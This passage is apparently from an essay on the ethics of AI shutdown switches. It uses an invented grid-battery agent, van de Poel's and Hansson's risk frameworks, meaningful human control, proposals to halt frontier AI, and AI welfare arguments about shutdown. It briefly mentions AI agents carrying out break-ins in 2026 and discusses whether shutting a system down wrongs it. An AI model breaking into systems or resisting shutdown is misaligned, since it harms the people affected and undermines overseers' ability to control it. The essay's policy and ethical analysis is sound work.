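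Delay can cause irreversible harm too. If delaying AI delays a cure by two years, some patients will die waiting for it. Precaution is therefore a clear guide only when one possible loss is much worse or more permanent than the other. Extinction is the clearest case, since it would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

### A system that pays its owner

An invented case shows how much these standards can differ. A company owns large batteries connected to a city's electricity grid and lets an AI agent decide when to charge and discharge them. The agent earns the company $50 million a year. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that it will black out the city's 500,000 households before staff shut it down, which would cost them $500 million in total. Without the shutdown switch, the blackout would last much longer and cost $5 billion. Nobody has asked the residents whether they accept this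 risk, and they receive none of the profit.

Without the switch, the expected loss would be $50 million a year, which would cancel the gain. With it, the expected loss is $5 million, so the project easily passes the first standard. But the average household loses $10 a year and gets nothing. The first step in Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) is to sort people according to whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. Here the company benefits and decides, while the residents only bear the risk.

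Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions for experimental technology and calls the list a first attempt. The company's shutdown switch helps meet some of these conditions, but much more is needed to meet them all.

| Condition | What the switch contributes |
|---|---|
| The company can and will stop or adapt the experiment | It makes stopping possible, but doesn't make the company willing |
| Harm is contained as far as reasonably possible | It shortens the blackout |
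| A democratically legitimate body has approved | Nothing |
| The people exposed can withdraw | Nothing; residents would have to leave the grid |
| Vulnerable people have extra protection, benefit particularly or are not exposed | Very little for someone on a home ventilator |
| Risks and benefits are fairly distributed | It reduces the risk but shares none of the profit |
| Harm is reversible, or the victims receive compensation | It limits the losses but doesn't repay them |

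The company could do much better. Paying every household $20 a year would cost it $10 million, leaving the average household $10 better off and the company with $40 million. It could also give backup batteries to people who rely on medical equipment, and ask the city council for approval. Residents might still object that they would receive only about a ninth of the net gain. Whether that share is fair is open to argument, but Hansson's rule calls for that kind of argument, and improving the switch would not settle it.

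### Why stopping is less than controlling

In debates about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" is the principle that people should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) noted that nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They proposed two conditions for such control, which they also applied to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

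The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They give the example of a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but had learned to look for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The program's users could have switched it off at any time, but having that ability would not have made the program respond to the right feature.

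The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Even if everyone involved could shut the weapon down, no one would meet both parts of the condition.

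The battery company could have the same problem. Its engineers might know that the agent misjudges demand in very cold weather, while the control-room staff who hold the switch do not. The staff would probably shut the agent down once the lights went out, but nobody with the switch would have known enough to prevent the blackout. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in June 2026, when they let the test behind the Hugging Face break-in continue.

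Being able to stop a system is also different from being responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, an executive who deployed the agent without training the staff would still be responsible if the staff reacted too slowly.

On this account, designers can keep a system under control without having a person watch every action, partly by limiting where it operates, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A switch is one means of control among several, and an operator who presses it by reflex when a light comes on adds very little control. Developers may find the tracing condition hardest to meet, since people often discover what a general-purpose model can do only after its release.

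Control doesn't make a system good, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it. The battery company could likewise control its agent well and still treat the residents unfairly.

### Proceeding, preparing to halt, or waiting for evidence

Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, would let development continue with a switch and other safeguards, such as testing and audits. Van de Poel's work supports this position well. He draws on David Collingridge's dilemma that people can easily change a new technology but don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel's answer is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and correct mistakes, and a switch makes some of those corrections possible.

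This argument supports trying an AI model in a few places and expanding its use slowly. It gives less support to releasing a model to millions of people on the same day, as companies often do, because that is not gradual even with a perfect shutdown switch. Gradual learning also requires early mistakes to be survivable.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises the more basic objection that asking how to make artificial general intelligence safe assumes people should build it at all. The paper argues that general intelligence may itself endanger the species that has it. Supporters of development can reply that this is too speculative to justify giving up the benefits of AI. But they can't use the switch to settle whether to build such a system, because a switch is a way of managing one that somebody has already decided to build.

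Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to prepare to stop frontier AI development everywhere. They compare four possible futures. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high if the US government races to dominate the field or if regulation stays as light as it was when they wrote, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and low if the world builds an "Off Switch" and then uses it to halt development.

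They admit that their preferred plan would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. They also give it a medium risk of locking in harmful values or conditions, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low, but this seems to depend on countries complying. If one country continued a secret project, a halt might hold back the more careful developers and leave the least careful in front. The power to stop AI everywhere would also be more dangerous if abused than the power to switch off one system.

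Barnett and Scher can reply that these are reasons to work on verification now, since nobody could improvise it in a crisis. They add that the ability to monitor and restrict AI would help against terrorism, even if fears of misaligned AI proved wrong. These arguments support preparing to halt more strongly than they support halting. Someone could favor the preparation but oppose measures such as the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced development immediately.

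Hansson's standard favours a halt more than simply adding up benefits and risks would. The right he describes protects people from risks that others impose on them, but doesn't obviously entitle anyone to a new technology. A developer could not override that right merely by pointing to large benefits for other people.

Others think the evidence does not yet justify broad mandates. Senator Rand Paul comes close to this view, since he wanted Congress to understand AI before imposing requirements on it. Van de Poel gives a good reason to worry about rules based on dramatic possibilities. In nanotechnology's "grey goo" scenario, tiny robots copied themselves until they had consumed all the matter on the planet. Even Eric Drexler, who developed the scenario, later said it was unlikely and other concerns deserved more attention. Lawmakers who focus on rogue AI might similarly neglect harms that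 are already happening, such as wrongful welfare debts.

Hansson's work suggests in reply that the evidence people need depends on what is at stake. He imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say that he knew it was unloaded, but would still object if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. Scientists should demand strong evidence before they put a claim in a textbook, but policymakers can reasonably act on less when the possible harm is severe. Policymakers still need science to distinguish serious warnings from weak ones.

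More burdensome measures need stronger evidence. Requiring the largest developers to keep a working shutdown switch is a much smaller step than banning their products, so it needs less. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 provide some evidence for such a requirement, although they are poor evidence that AI will cause extinction. Paul's objection is therefore stronger against a vague or expensive mandate than against a narrow shutdown requirement.

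### Whether a shutdown could wrong the system

If an AI system can have interests, shutting it down might harm it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some current systems may have wellbeing, though it accepts that its arguments are inconclusive and that the uncertainty may be permanent. It concludes that lowering an AI's wellbeing without an offsetting benefit would be wrong. This would hardly rule out an emergency stop, since protecting people from serious harm is a large benefit, and a stop that preserves the model's weights may well be less harmful than deleting them. The conflict may be sharper in everyday safety work. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes a concern that some standard safety practices, such as tests that deceive a model about its situation, would be ethically fraught if models had interests. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that balancing rights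 and giving due process can reconcile AI rights with safety, though in an emergency most of the process would probably have to come after the stop. Concern for the system can also be a reason to stop. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) says that organisations which come to believe they have accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause their work and not deploy the system.
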